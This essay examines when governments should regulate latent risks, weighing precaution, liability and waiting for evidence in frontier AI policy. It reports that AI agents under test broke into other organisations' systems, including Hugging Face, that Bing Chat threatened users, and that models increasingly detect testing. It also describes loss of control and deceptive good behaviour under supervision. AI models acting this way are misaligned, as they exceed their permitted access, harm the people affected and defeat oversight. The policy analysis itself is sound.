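# When governments regulate risks before harm is visible, and what this means for frontier AI

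## What a latent risk is, and why the timing of regulation is hard

Governments regulate some dangers before anyone has come to harm, and others only after people have died. A drug company must test a new medicine in trials before selling it. Cars had been killing Americans for more than sixty years before federal rules required seat belts in new cars in 1968. When to step in is an old question in public health and environmental law, and legislators have recently been asking it about artificial intelligence.

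A latent risk is one where there is reason to expect harm, but nobody has yet observed the harm or can yet trace it to its cause. Harm is visible once it has occurred and people publicly attribute it to its cause. So a risk can still be latent when the harm is well under way, if nobody knows what is causing it. Early action is a binding rule, ban or official restriction that a government adopts before the harm it addresses is visible.

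### Three kinds of latent risk

Some latent harms begin decades before they are visible. Cancers caused by asbestos typically appeared twenty to fifty years after workers breathed in the fibres, so a factory could look safe for a generation even though its workers had already been harmed.

Some harm is predicted from a mechanism before anyone observes it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from the gases in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. No instrument had yet recorded any such loss. Other scientists can check each step of a prediction like this, even when a regulator has no victims to count.

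Other risks are rare catastrophes that have never happened, such as a nuclear war started by a malfunctioning warning system. Near misses are a reason to worry, but nobody can work out how often a disaster will happen from a record of zero events. If a disaster has a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the chance of twenty years without one is about 82 percent (0.99^20). Twenty years without a disaster is therefore only weak evidence that the yearly risk is zero rather than 1 percent.

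In a 2024 article in the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt calls large-scale AI risks "algorithmic black swans". He borrows "black swan" from Nassim Taleb, who used it for extreme events that are hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards. Kolt argues that lawmakers tend to overlook such events, partly because conventional risk analysis encourages them to dismiss risks that seem improbable or are hard to measure.

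### Rules before harm and liability after it

A government can set rules for a dangerous activity in advance, such as a licence requirement, a safety standard or a ban, or it can leave the activity alone and let the courts make the responsible party pay once somebody is hurt. The second approach, liability, is attractive when a risk is latent because no official has to forecast anything. The firm usually knows its product better than a regulator does, and if it expects to pay for all the damage it causes, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the damage that precaution prevents.

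That reasoning fails when the harm exceeds the firm's assets. Take a company with $20 billion in assets whose product has a 1 in 100 chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, so a precaution that costs $1 billion and removes the risk is well worth taking. But the company can lose at most its $20 billion, so its own expected loss is $200 million and it will turn the precaution down. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof", because a court can award more than the firm can pay.

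Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, argues that AI developers are partly in this position, and that market selection makes the problem worse because the developers who do best are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. He borrows his remedy from nuclear power. Developers alone would be liable, and their liability would be strict, meaning they would pay even if nobody proved fault. The law would cap their liability and require them to insure against it. Bankruptcy already limits what any firm pays, and Trout would set the cap well above that level, so the cap would not be a gift to the industry. He thinks that raising it much beyond $200 billion would make developers less active without making them more careful. Developers would pay an insurance premium every year whether or not anything went wrong, which would turn an uncertain future cost into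 a certain present one.

This is a reasonable repair, but also a partial concession, because compulsory insurance is itself a rule that governments adopt before the harm. It depends on insurers being able to model accidents for which they have no claims history. Nuclear insurers do this with specialised engineers and regular inspections, but it seems much less certain that anyone could do the same for AI models, whose makers often cannot explain a given output. Trout does not offer the scheme as a full substitute for regulation, and he leaves the government responsible for losses that no insurer could bear.

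Liability also deters poorly when nobody can trace the harm. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with contributions from more than 100 experts, notes that private firms have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. With AI, responsibility is spread across the company that trained the model, the company that built an application on it, the business that deployed the application and the person who used it. Much of the information a claimant would need is not public. Someone who loses their savings to a voice-cloning scam may never learn which model produced the voice. Some experts still expect liability to play an important role in protecting victims, and they may well be right about ordinary, attributable injuries, but the difficulty is greatest for the kinds of harm that tend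 to stay latent.

### The Collingridge dilemma

If liability after the event is not enough, someone has to decide when to write rules. David Collingridge of the University of Aston described why this is hard in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, governments could easily change its course, but they cannot foresee its effects, which appear only with development and wide use. By the time the effects are plain, factories, jobs, habits and other technologies have developed around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

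*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) uses the internet to show how early technical decisions can persist even as risks emerge. It concludes that the early period, when designs can still be changed, is valuable to policymakers. This gives some support to early regulation, but a mistaken rule can also become entrenched.

Collingridge's answer was for societies to prefer technologies they could correct, rather than to ban technologies until somebody proved them safe. He favoured flexible designs, decentralised decisions, small steps, and errors that do little enough harm to learn from. He distrusted any technology whose design ruled out such trial and error. The common practice of publishing an AI model's weights fits poorly with that standard. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and once they are published, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run them. Bengio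 and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. This is an example of irreversibility, where a harm, or the spread of a technology, cannot be undone without unacceptable expense or disruption.

The dilemma describes only a tendency. Molina and Rowland foresaw an effect early, and some well-established products have been easier to withdraw than others. The difficulty of late control has to be determined case by case.

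### Frontier AI: what is visible and what is still latent

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that develop them. A general-purpose model can handle many kinds of task, such as writing, programming and analysing images, while most earlier systems handled one. Because the definition is relative, a model at the frontier this year will probably not be there next year. Legislators need a more fixed criterion, and some rules use the amount of computing power used in training. Bengio and colleagues warn that this criterion may be becoming less reliable, because developers can now also improve a model's performance by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

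Several harms from these systems are already visible. Criminals have used cloned voices and fabricated video to pose as executives, and in documented cases have tricked employees into transferring millions. In November 2025 one AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 percent of the effort of a break-in to computer systems, and in 2026 AI agents under test at OpenAI and Anthropic got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. These harms are not well measured, though. Bengio and colleagues found little systematic data on how common AI-enabled fraud is, and could not say whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of cyberattacks, since better detection might explain part of the rise.

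Mass-casualty misuse, in which a model helps someone with little training make a biological or chemical weapon, is still a latent risk. Laboratory evidence supports parts of the mechanism. In one test, an OpenAI model from 2025 outperformed 94 percent of specialists at troubleshooting virology procedures. The same year, several developers added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. But some experts argue that most beginners would still fail to obtain the equipment and regulated materials or to carry out the procedures. Testing this directly is nearly impossible, because researchers who studied weapon-making itself could breach national security law or the treaties against such weapons. They instead measure how much models help with harmless stand-in tasks, and then have to guess how far the results apply to weapon-making.

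Loss of human control is latent in a deeper sense, because existing AI systems appear to lack the capabilities for it. Bengio and colleagues, who define it as scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, made this judgement from research published before December 2025. They also reported that models had become more likely to recognise when they were being tested. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think the whole scenario is implausible. An intrusion that a developer detects and stops does not meet the definition, but it does affect estimates of how likely loss of control is.

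Frontier AI poses several kinds of latent risk. The weapons risk is closest to the ozone prediction, because scientists can partly check the mechanism. Loss of control belongs with the catastrophes that have never happened. Some slower effects might turn out like asbestos. There are early signs that relying on AI tools weakens critical thinking, but few studies have followed users long enough to tell whether the damage lasts.

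### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues call the AI version of this timing problem the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers must decide about a new technology before there is strong evidence of its benefits or risks. They may adopt useless or harmful rules if they act early, but society may suffer serious damage while they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge described a similar problem, but his concern about waiting was that a technology would become too entrenched to change. The evidence dilemma also covers harm that occurs before the evidence is conclusive.

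The dilemma is sharper for AI. Capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years. Developers hold much of the relevant information and keep a good part of it private. Tests before release do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and they are even less reliable if the model can tell a test from real use. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applied this dilemma to loss of control. If progress were extremely rapid, and if systems commonly behaved well under supervision while pursuing other aims, waiting until the risk was clear might not leave enough time for the technical work needed to respond.

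Frontier AI companies face the same choice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a research plan from Google DeepMind, acknowledges that precautions based on thin evidence are more likely to backfire, but still rejects "observe and mitigate" as a policy for severe harms. It does defer work on some risks, because safeguards are much easier to design once developers know how a capability will arise, and because later evidence may show that a worry was unfounded. Waiting makes sense only if capabilities grow without large sudden jumps. The plan assumes there will be no such jumps as long as inputs increase steadily, and anyone who doubts this should be less willing to defer.

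The severity of the dilemma also depends on what counts as evidence. *The California Report* counts modelling, simulation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) alongside observed harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) goes further and argues that the first aim of regulation should be to help people identify and study the risks. This seems right, because policy partly determines how much evidence there is. A disclosure rule, which makes a company report or publish something without forbidding it to build or sell, can increase the supply. But more disclosure will not produce data on an event that has never occurred.

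### When regulators should act, and when they do

When regulators should act early is a different question from when they do. The first depends on probabilities, costs and what can be reversed, and the second depends on interests, voters and events. Kolt's article makes a claim about psychology and politics, that lawmakers overlook rare disasters, and a recommendation, that they give worst cases more weight when they compare costs and benefits. Either could be right without the other. Evidence that governments mostly regulate after disasters would not show that waiting was wise, and a government that acted early and turned out to be right may have had motives that had little to do with the forecast.

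There are three main views on what regulators should do. The first is that governments should act before there are victims if they have a credible reason to expect damage that could be serious or irreversible. The second is that they should wait for evidence of harm, because rules based on forecasts often miss their target and prevent benefits that then go unseen. The third is that they should build knowledge and capacity now and set triggers in advance, which are conditions that bring a stated duty or power into force when they are met.

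## The case for acting before harm is visible

People who want governments to act early often argue that conclusive proof of a disaster may arrive only with the disaster. In 1991, when the evidence that humans were warming the climate was weaker than it is now, small island states were pressing for a climate treaty. Robert van Lierop, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations, told the negotiators that these states could not risk waiting for certainty. "The proof, we fear, will kill us," he said. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, compare his argument with the one many AI experts now make about advanced AI.

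### Weak and strong versions of the precautionary principle

The usual legal form of this idea is the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible damage. It grew out of German environmental policy in the 1970s, and by the early 2000s at least fourteen international documents contained some version of it. The versions differ widely in what they require of governments.

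The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). Under it, governments may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". They can still decline to act because the measure costs too much, the damage would be minor, or there is too little reason to suspect any damage, so whoever wants a restriction still has to make the case for it.

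A strong version of the precautionary principle appeared in 1982 in the United Nations' World Charter for Nature, under which activities should not go ahead while their potential adverse effects are not fully understood. Scientists, lawyers, officials and environmental activists produced a widely publicised later version in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The *Wingspread Statement on the Precautionary Principle*, published by the Science and Environmental Health Network, says that governments should take precautions whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment". The harm need not be serious or irreversible, and there is no condition about cost. Whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof, and decision-makers must consider all the alternatives, including not going ahead.

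Suppose two animal studies link a new pesticide to nerve damage and a third finds nothing. Under the Rio wording, a regulator may restrict the pesticide if the possible damage is serious and the restriction is cost-effective, and the manufacturer cannot block this just by citing the conflicting studies. Under the Wingspread wording, the regulator has to take precautions, and the manufacturer has to show that the pesticide is safe. Drug approval already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer in roughly this way. A 1992 treaty on the north-east Atlantic put a similar burden on states that wanted to keep the option of dumping certain radioactive wastes at sea. They had to report studies showing that the dumping would not endanger people or marine life.

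There is a good practical argument for reversing the burden of proof. Christopher Weeramantry, a judge at the International Court of Justice, pointed out in a 1995 dissent on French nuclear tests that the party creating a danger may hold most of the information about it. If the public has to prove the danger, that party gains by keeping quiet. But in a 2010 ruling on a dispute over pulp mills, the court declined to treat precaution as reversing the burden of proof, and Druzin and colleagues concede that this reading does not yet have enough international support.

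### The argument from catastrophe

Regulators normally compare the cost of a precaution with the loss they expect it to prevent, which is the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. This works well for road accidents, which happen often enough for regulators to estimate their probability, but badly for a disaster that has never happened.

Suppose a $50 billion precaution would entirely prevent a disaster that would cost $100 trillion. If the probability of the disaster is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $1 trillion, twenty times the cost of the precaution. If the probability is 1 in 100,000, the expected loss is $1 billion, and the precaution costs fifty times that. Reasonable people could defend either probability from the same thin evidence, so whether the precaution is worth its cost depends almost entirely on whose guess the regulator uses.

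Defenders of early action therefore compare two mistakes a government could make. If it takes the precaution and the danger turns out to be imaginary, society wastes $50 billion but can repeal the rule. If it does nothing and the danger is real, society loses $100 trillion and, if the damage is irreversible, cannot try again. When nobody can say which mistake is more likely, it seems sensible to risk the one society can recover from. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry several times the expected load, accepting some wasted steel in exchange for a margin of safety.

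A regulator faced with competing estimates need not give up on probabilities, because it can average them. Averaging tends to favor precaution because the higher estimate dominates the result. In the example, if a government gave the 1-in-100 estimate only a 5 percent chance of being right and otherwise accepted 1 in 100,000, the expected benefit of the precaution would still slightly exceed its cost.

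The argument is also weakest here, because if the imagined loss is large enough, even a minute probability will justify almost any expense, and it is easy to imagine large losses. The argument therefore needs a test of which dangers are credible. Druzin and colleagues report that in 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that the duty of precaution applies where there are "plausible indications of potential risks". The 1974 ozone prediction would have passed this test easily, since other chemists could check each step. It is harder to say whether loss of human control over AI would pass, because experts disagree about whether it is plausible at all.

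Even the precautionary principle's best-known critic, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, accepts part of the argument. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he agrees that governments should take precautions against worst cases when catastrophe is possible. He argues that people sometimes underestimate how much a catastrophic loss should count, even at a low probability, and that politicians may delay without good reason when the costs are immediate and the benefits are far off. He also relies on the distinction between risk, where the odds are known, and uncertainty, where they are not.

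Sunstein treats irreversible harm separately. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he argues that regulators who do not know how large or likely such a harm is should pay something now to keep the ability to prevent it later, as an investor might buy an option. How much they should pay depends partly on what they can expect to learn in the meantime.

These concessions are real but limited. Druzin and colleagues quote Sunstein's statement in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that "a large margin of safety makes a great deal of sense". He applies this to potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign probabilities, and he still wants regulators to choose the cheapest way of reaching their goal. Keeping an option open may also cost far less than a ban.

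### From environmental law to AI

Druzin and colleagues, three law professors in Hong Kong, think that international law already obliges states to act against the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They distinguish between risks that scientists agree exist, risks whose likelihood is unclear, and threats whose existence scientists dispute. They put extinction from AI in the last group but argue that precaution still applies. In their view, enough leading experts are worried for it to count as a threat of serious or irreversible damage, so under the Rio Declaration scientific disagreement does not excuse inaction. They cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of the AI researchers who responded thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

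From this they conclude that states have duties to regulate with due diligence and to cooperate with each other. They also appeal to the right to life, partly because human rights courts can hear complaints that might have no other tribunal. They want the burden of proof to move to developers, with AI products kept off the market until their potential adverse effects are "fully understood".

The claim that states may restrict AI on these grounds is much better supported than the claim that they must. In a 2001 dispute over asbestos, the World Trade Organization's appeals body held that a government may base health policy on a minority scientific opinion from qualified and respected sources. A government that sided with worried AI researchers against a sceptical majority could make the same argument. But in 1998 the same body said the precautionary principle still awaited "authoritative formulation"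 outside environmental law, and some scholars think that in general international law it applies only to the environment.

The evidence of danger is also weaker than the legal argument implies. A survey of experts is some reason for concern, but it measures opinion and does not provide a mechanism that outsiders can check. The "fully understood" test also seems too strict. Developers often cannot explain why a current model produces a given output, so the test would probably keep every new model off the market indefinitely. That outcome is hard to reconcile with the Rio condition that measures be cost-effective.

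### What counts as evidence before the harm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* gives a more modest reason for acting early: good evidence can exist before anyone observes the harm. It notes that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive damage without watching one explode. The report draws on models, simulations and historical comparisons, mainly with tobacco and oil, where companies knew things that regulators did not.

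By the early 1950s, researchers had published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and in 1954 a study by the American Cancer Society found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers. Smokers were already dying, and the risk was hidden only in that the public could not yet trace the deaths to cigarettes. Tobacco companies tried to keep it hidden by paying for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while their own private research confirmed the harm. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first federal rule came in 1966 and required a single line on each packet saying that smoking might be hazardous. Weaker federal regulation also overrode tougher action by the states. The companies' files became public largely through lawsuits, which ended in a 1998 settlement that cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

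The oil companies' knowledge differed in that it was a forecast. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures, melting ice caps and rising seas. Researchers at what is now ExxonMobil later modeled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, according to *The California Report*. In public, the company called such projections speculative. In 1980 the trade association published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer had warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". A review for the British government later estimated that unchecked climate change could cost 5 percent of world output each year, and perhaps as much as 20 percent, while cutting emissions would cost about 1 percent.

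These histories support disclosure rules and independent checks more directly than they support bans. Regulators could have used the oil companies' research if the companies had been required to disclose it. The tobacco case is less encouraging, because much of the evidence was already public and the first federal rule still took more than a decade. Both warnings also turned out to be correct, so these two cases don't show how often early warnings are right.

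The comparison with AI is even looser. *The California Report* does not claim that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil firms, and it notes that many AI companies have published safety frameworks and called for transparency. The oil industry also had a fairly accurate internal forecast, while AI developers' tests are a much less reliable guide. Requiring developers to disclose everything would therefore improve the evidence but would not settle how dangerous their models are.

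### Does precaution forbid everything?

The main objection to this view is that restrictions also create risks. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that the strong form of the principle "leads in no direction at all". A regulator who must avoid every threat of harm has no options left when both acting and not acting create such threats. For example, longer trials of a new medicine protect patients from unknown side effects, but other patients may die of the disease while the trials go on. The Wingspread wording counts against approving the medicine and, if applied consistently, against delaying it too.

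Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle appears to give guidance only because people notice some risks and overlook others. They mind a loss more than missing an equal gain, so they give more weight to a new drug's side effects than to the cures they would miss without it. They tend to trust nature and distrust new technology. Vivid dangers come to mind more easily than common ones, and fear of an outcome can make people ignore how likely it is. People also overlook a rule's side effects when they focus on a single problem. This is a plausible account of many scares, but it does not show that people always exaggerate danger. Sunstein's own exception for catastrophes rests partly on people's tendency to underestimate some risks.

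The objection is clearly a serious one for AI. A rule that delays a more capable model might also delay a medical discovery or a better defence against hackers, and a rule that binds only careful developers could let careless ones take the lead.

This objection is much weaker against the Rio wording, however, and Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, calls the weakest versions of the principle sensible. Defenders can reply that precaution applies only above a threshold of damage and irreversibility. Most harms from a restriction, such as lost sales or a late product, fall below that threshold, so the principle does not condemn the restriction. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Wall Street Journal Editorial Revives the Sport of Precaution Bashing* similarly argues that offshore drilling and energy saving should not be treated as equivalent, because drilling risks catastrophic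 and irreversible harm, while saving energy to reduce the need for wells carries no appreciable risk.

This reply works when there is a catastrophe on only one side of the choice. Even then, irreversibility alone cannot set the threshold. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs only one way. The death of someone waiting for a medicine is irreversible on any definition. The threshold therefore has to depend mainly on the scale of the harm, and a principle restricted to catastrophic harms is close to the exception that Sunstein already accepts. The Wingspread wording has no such threshold, so the reply cannot be used to defend it.

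The reply fails when both restricting a technology and leaving it alone could lead to catastrophe. Restricting AI might prevent someone from using it to engineer a pandemic, but it might also hold back the tools that would stop a natural one. If both possibilities are credible, regulators still have to compare their likelihoods, at least roughly. How serious this problem is depends on the restriction. If developers have to test a model for dangerous capabilities and delay its release by a few months, society can recover most of what it loses, and the case for precaution is fairly strong. A worldwide halt lasting decades could do as much harm as the disaster it was meant to prevent, and the precautionary principle is little help in deciding whether to impose one.

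## The case for waiting until there is evidence of harm

Most people who want governments to wait for evidence of harm accept that some regulation will eventually be necessary. Besides doubting forecasts and worrying about lost benefits, they argue that early rules favour large companies, and that courts and existing statutes can deal with most of the harm in the meantime.

### The proactionary principle

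The philosopher Max More wrote a reply to the precautionary principle after a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a group of technology enthusiasts. His revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), places the burden of proof on whoever proposes a restriction. More argues that regulators should deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones, and should consider restricting an activity only if the possible harm has "both significant probability and severity". He says they must also count the opportunities that a restriction would destroy. When something goes wrong, he generally prefers compensation and repair to prohibition.

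In the earlier example of the pesticide with conflicting animal studies, More's rule would require campaigners to show that serious damage was fairly likely, and the regulator would weigh that damage against the crops farmers would lose to insects. This is a fair correction to the Wingspread wording, but it puts an equally heavy burden of proof on the other side. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a worldwide catastrophe might well fail More's probability test. He tells regulators to prioritize irreversible damage, but only when they are choosing between measures, after the danger has passed the test.

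### Guessing what form the technology will take

In *A Moving Target*, the policy writer Anton Leicht uses the European Union's AI Act to show how legislators can guess wrong about a young technology. Its drafters began with rules for AI systems in particular uses. When powerful general-purpose models arrived, the drafters added provisions for them at the last minute. Developers soon changed their methods again, and officials had to adjust further through a code of practice. Leicht doubts that anyone yet knows whether comprehensive rules should apply to models, to the systems built on them, or to the companies.

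Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, made a similar complaint to the interviewer Robert Wiblin: "We just don't know enough yet about the shape of this technology." He worries that early rules could commit society to solving the wrong problem, such as rogue AI when the real danger is that a few people gain too much power.

Some of the AI Act's early choices still cause problems. According to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, the drafters wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for AI systems and didn't adapt it when they added rules for models. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Of the kinds of harm in the definition, only serious harm to property or the environment could plausibly apply. This is good evidence that rules drafted early become outdated, but weaker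 evidence for waiting, because the incident would not have been covered without a reporting rule either. A rule that targets the wrong things does harm when it is expensive to follow or stops legislators from writing a better one.

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, used the internet's history to argue for waiting in its March 2025 review of a draft of *The California Report*. The draft described a missed opportunity to secure the internet. The Project places that opportunity around 1975, six years before engineers defined the Internet Protocol and while the Bell telephone monopoly was still in place. It argues that regulators would have guessed wrong about most of the problems and that the telephone companies would have used the rules to protect their revenue. It concludes that governments can usefully anticipate three or four years ahead at most.

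That limit leaves more room for early action on AI than the review suggests. Developers already test whether their models give dangerous help with weapons and hacking, so a rule about those dangers would not require forecasting further ahead. The review also found no evidence that frontier models had made a large difference to malware and similar attacks. That finding is harder to defend after the intrusions of 2025 and 2026.

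Advocates of waiting would regulate uses of AI, such as flight control, rather than the models. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) gives this some support. Policymakers spent the past decade designing rules around predictive AI, which can be used to estimate who will repay a loan, for example. Many of the features they relied on matter less for generative AI, which produces text and images, and the paper recommends rules aimed at uses and effects. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024) present the case for regulating the technology as well as its uses, because its risks range so widely. The Hugging Face intrusion seems to support their approach, since the agents were taking part in a test and a sector regulator would have had no application to police.

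### How the compute threshold lost its accuracy

The clearest example of a mistimed target is the computing power, or compute, used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and the developer must assess and reduce that risk. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, used a threshold ten times higher.

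In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) explains why compute thresholds looked sensible. For several years, developers improved their models mainly by putting more compute and data into pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and the gains were roughly predictable. The chips were scarce and expensive, so regulators could see who was training large models, and a high threshold spared small companies and ordinary users.

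Developers then began training existing models to work through problems in steps and letting them compute for longer on each question. The extra computation happens after training, so it does not obviously count towards the threshold.

By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per weight for every token, or fragment of a word, in the training text. Suppose one company trains a model with 200 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens. That takes 1.8 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold, so the law presumes the model is dangerous. A second company trains a model with 70 billion weights on the same text, then uses another 10 percent as many operations to train it to reason. Its total is about 6.9 × 10^24, which is below the threshold. If the second model solves harder problems because it works on each for several minutes, the presumption applies only to the weaker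 model.

The European Commission can partly correct this because it can also designate a model based on its capabilities. Caputo still expects the number to matter a lot in practice, since it is the only clear cut-off in the law. But he was writing in early 2025, when leading companies were reportedly disappointed with their latest pretraining runs. He acknowledged that technical breakthroughs might make pretraining the main source of progress again.

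How much a poor threshold matters depends on what happens to a company that crosses it. Casper and colleagues argue that if the company only has to register its model, the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork. But if the rule prevents a release, a poor threshold could keep a useful and harmless product off the market. The history of compute thresholds is therefore a much better reason to delay restrictions than to delay registration.

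### What early rules cost

Complying with a rule often costs about the same whatever the size of the firm. If testing and legal advice cost $2 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion spends 0.02 percent of its revenue on them, while a start-up with revenue of $4 million spends half. Critics suspect that large companies welcome this. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported that at a 2023 Senate hearing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "a great analogy" for what AI needed. The unequal burden is a sound objection to a licence that every developer must obtain, but a rule that applies only above a compute threshold exempts most newcomers.

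The benefits that a rule prevents may matter more. Yun (2024), in *The Folly of AI Regulation*, points out that a rule can succeed against the harm it addresses and still leave society worse off if it slows innovation. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, imagines a start-up in 2028 with a model that detects pancreatic cancer six months earlier than the best radiologists. Patients never get it, because a broad state law from 2025 puts every "automated decision system" through the same bias procedure. (The usual historical example is Britain's Red Flag Acts, which held back early road vehicles.)

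Suppose such a model would save 2,000 lives a year and an approval process delays it by eighteen months, so that 3,000 people die who would have been saved. If the process has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing an accident that would kill a million people, it saves 1,000 lives on average, fewer than the delay loses. If the chance is 1 in 100, it saves 10,000 on average, and the delay is justified. Deciding whether to require approval therefore means estimating the danger as well as counting the lost benefits.

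They are also forecasts. The Cato Institute's *Why AI Overregulation Could Kill World’s Next Tech Revolution* cites optimistic estimates that AI could raise GDP by 8 or even 15 percent, but nobody has observed such gains either. Anyone who requires evidence before counting a harm should hold benefits to the same standard. Frazier's example is an argument against applying one procedure to all software, and it is much weaker against a rule that covers only the few most capable models.

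Supporters of waiting have good reason to doubt that a government could repeal a precaution that turned out to be unnecessary, though the case for early action assumed it could. The newsletter article *The negative feedback loop that could 'doom' AI* argues that some laws, such as the US environmental review law of 1970, have lasted for decades with little effort to improve them after their faults became obvious. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research group generally sceptical of regulation, suggests that future AI rules should expire unless legislators renew them. That would considerably reduce the harm from a mistaken rule, but it would also give opponents of a good rule a regular chance to end it.

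### What existing law already covers

Much of the harm that people fear from AI is already illegal. Using a cloned voice to trick an employee into transferring money is fraud, and an employer who rejects applicants because of their race breaks the law whether or not software made the choice. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Regulation and the Case for a Federal Moratorium* argues that the theoretical possibility of new harms does not show that new rules are needed. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further, arguing that "the law must not chase" technology, however fast it moves.

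This argument seems right for ordinary injuries with an identifiable culprit. A special statute against AI fraud may achieve less than paying for more investigators. The argument does not extend to harms for which liability works badly because the damage exceeds the company's assets or nobody can trace it. A law against fraud also doesn't give anyone a reason to find out in advance what a new model can do.

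The moratorium paper cites commercial spaceflight as a precedent. The US government deliberately held back from regulating it, and companies such as SpaceX and Blue Origin grew. But Congress mainly limited rules for the safety of people on board, who had accepted the risk, and regulators kept their power to protect people on the ground. Most of the people a serious AI accident would hurt are like those on the ground, because they haven't agreed to the risk.

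Some supporters of waiting want a law that requires governments to wait. *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) recommended such a moratorium to a congressional committee. In July 2025, however, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI rules from a budget bill. Leicht thinks comprehensive regulation is premature, but he welcomed the vote because governments might need to act urgently at any point. He concedes that by the time a new kind of AI has clearly become important enough to regulate, it may be too late. This concession makes his position quite different from simply waiting for victims.

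### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

The Trump administration has cited the lack of observed harm to argue against state laws. *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (Bullock, 2025) describes a draft order that leaked on 19 November 2025. The drafters complained that California's new disclosure law rested on "purely speculative suspicion", in a passage quoted by The American Spectator's *Finally an Intelligent Human Approach To AI*. In early 2026 the administration proposed a light-touch national framework. By late May, according to the Washington Examiner's *If the administration panics at every AI advance* (2026), the administration appeared to be retreating, and some officials wanted the White House to regulate AI "like an FDA drug".

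Some resistance to regulation comes from fear of losing a race with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) calls the result the "Regulation Sacrifice" and argues that the security dangers of AI call for stronger rules. This fear is separate from the case for waiting, because someone who accepts the race argument could still oppose regulation after the harm was visible.

When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". Researchers disagree about how much evidence governments should require before acting. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, published the same year, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors asked for "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopted "highly committal policy". Casper and colleagues replied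 that too high a standard can delay action and make the missing evidence harder to gather.

Critics of waiting argue mainly that the available evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat assistant sometimes threatened users after its release in February 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on the causes. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. A good record can mislead too, since the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before the launch that destroyed it. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) adds that geologists expected Mount St. Helens to erupt although it had been quiet for over a century. But geologists could study earlier eruptions, and nobody has a comparable record for loss of control over AI.

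Casper and colleagues also question motives. They compare recent calls for more evidence with statements from the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, and report that five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. Holbrook and Briggle (2013), in *Knowing and acting*, argue more generally that how much knowledge people demand before acting probably depends on what they stand to gain or lose. This is a reason to read such calls carefully, but people with an interest in delay can still be right about the evidence. Bommasani's group listed industry ties when it restated its position in 2025.

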